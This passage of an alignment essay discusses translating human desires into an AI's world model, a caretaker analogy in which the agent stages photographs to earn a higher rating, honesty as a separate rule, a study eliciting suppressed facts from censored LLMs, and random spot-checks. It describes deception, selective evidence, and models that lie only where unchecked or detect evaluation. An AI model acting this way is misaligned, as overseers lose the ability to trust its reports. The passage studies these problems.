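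Wentworth's extreme example is a man who wants ghosts to be happy. If ghosts don't exist, the system can't find them, however good its model of the world is. Adopting the man's model would make its predictions worse, because that model contains ghosts, but its own model contains nothing his wish could apply to. A philosopher could say that the desire is unfulfilled because no happy ghosts exist, but this doesn't tell the system what to do for him.

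Ordinary desires raise the problem in a milder form. Suppose the caretaker saves some of the dying trees by grafting their branches onto new roots. A detailed biological model could describe every branch and root without settling whether this is still the orchard that Ana's mother left. Asking Ana would be sensible. Her answer would be another report, but she is a much better authority on what she wants than on whether the trees are alive.

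Asking people to compare outcomes doesn't solve the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and learns from how she ranks them. She ranks a world low if the pictures show mass graves, but she doesn't notice killings that the pictures leave out, so the system may conclude that she wants to keep mass killings out of the news. She could rank the system's actions instead, but then she would have to predict all their effects herself. Her behaviour also doesn't reveal how much she cares about people whom none of her choices affect.

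*Natural Latents* (2025) offers some reason for optimism. It gives conditions under which one agent's concepts are guaranteed to translate into another's, even if they model the same observations differently. The guarantee still applies when the conditions hold only approximately. The paper also points out that people understand one another, and that neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognize. Concepts like trees and diamonds are probably easy to translate, for the same reasons that people agree about them. Forgiveness is likely to be harder, and ghosts may be impossible to translate.

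### Honesty as a rule of its own

When Ana adds a question about honesty to her rating form, honesty becomes one more way to earn points. Suppose she never finds out about staged photographs. The caretaker then scores 90 by staging them and 30 by looking after the trees, after subtracting 60 for the work. A bonus of 50 for actual honesty would raise his score for looking after the trees to 80, so he would still score higher by deceiving her. If honesty is instead a separate rule, he must choose the highest-scoring honest option, which rules out staging the photographs however many points it would earn.

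A rule against deceiving Ana also has an advantage over better measurement, because it would stop both the caretaker who wants the money and the kind one who hides the death of the trees for her sake. The kind caretaker isn't exploiting a rating, so an accurate count of trees wouldn't change his mind. With the rule, no one would first have to settle whether a comforting false belief is good for her.

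Honesty is also less demanding than truthfulness, because an agent can always be honest even though nobody can always be right. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives what the speaker thinks most likely. A caretaker who looks over the wrong wall and reports that the orchard is alive is honest but not truthful.

These definitions apply only to answers, but someone can mislead without answering falsely. The caretaker might send real photographs of the three trees that survived and hope Ana doesn't ask about the rest. A useful rule would also have to cover misleadingly selective evidence and misleading silence, and it is much harder to say exactly when these are dishonest.

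The main objection is that somebody has to judge from evidence whether the agent is following the rule. If the judge relies on how honest a report *seems*, training will reward seeming honest. Even an enormous penalty has no effect if nobody can detect a breach. A rule that works only through punishment is therefore another term in the score. Christiano raises a related worry in *Returning to ARC* that penalizing bad behaviour may produce models that only try harder to avoid the penalty.

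*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) shows what honesty training can achieve when outsiders know the facts. The researchers studied Chinese models that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but sometimes answer correctly, so they evidently have the information. Training the models to be honest on unrelated topics was among the most reliable ways of getting more truthful answers, though no method removed all the false ones. The models were also good at identifying their own false statements when asked.

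The researchers used another AI model to score the answers against a list of more than 1,500 facts, which they had collected from a model without the same censorship and checked with a third. This is sensible for well-documented history, but nobody could draw up such a list for the contents of a vault when the only camera is showing a false picture.

The objection is weaker than it seems, because a judge doesn't have to check the claim that matters most. Ana may be unable to check what the caretaker says about the orchard, but her cousin could check what he says about the fence, the well and the price of fertilizer. If the cousin checks one report in ten at random, a caretaker who tells 20 lies has only a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of getting away with all of them. This works only if he can't tell which reports the cousin will check. Otherwise, he will tell the truth in those and lie in the others.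 Christiano thinks AI systems already detect when people are evaluating them.
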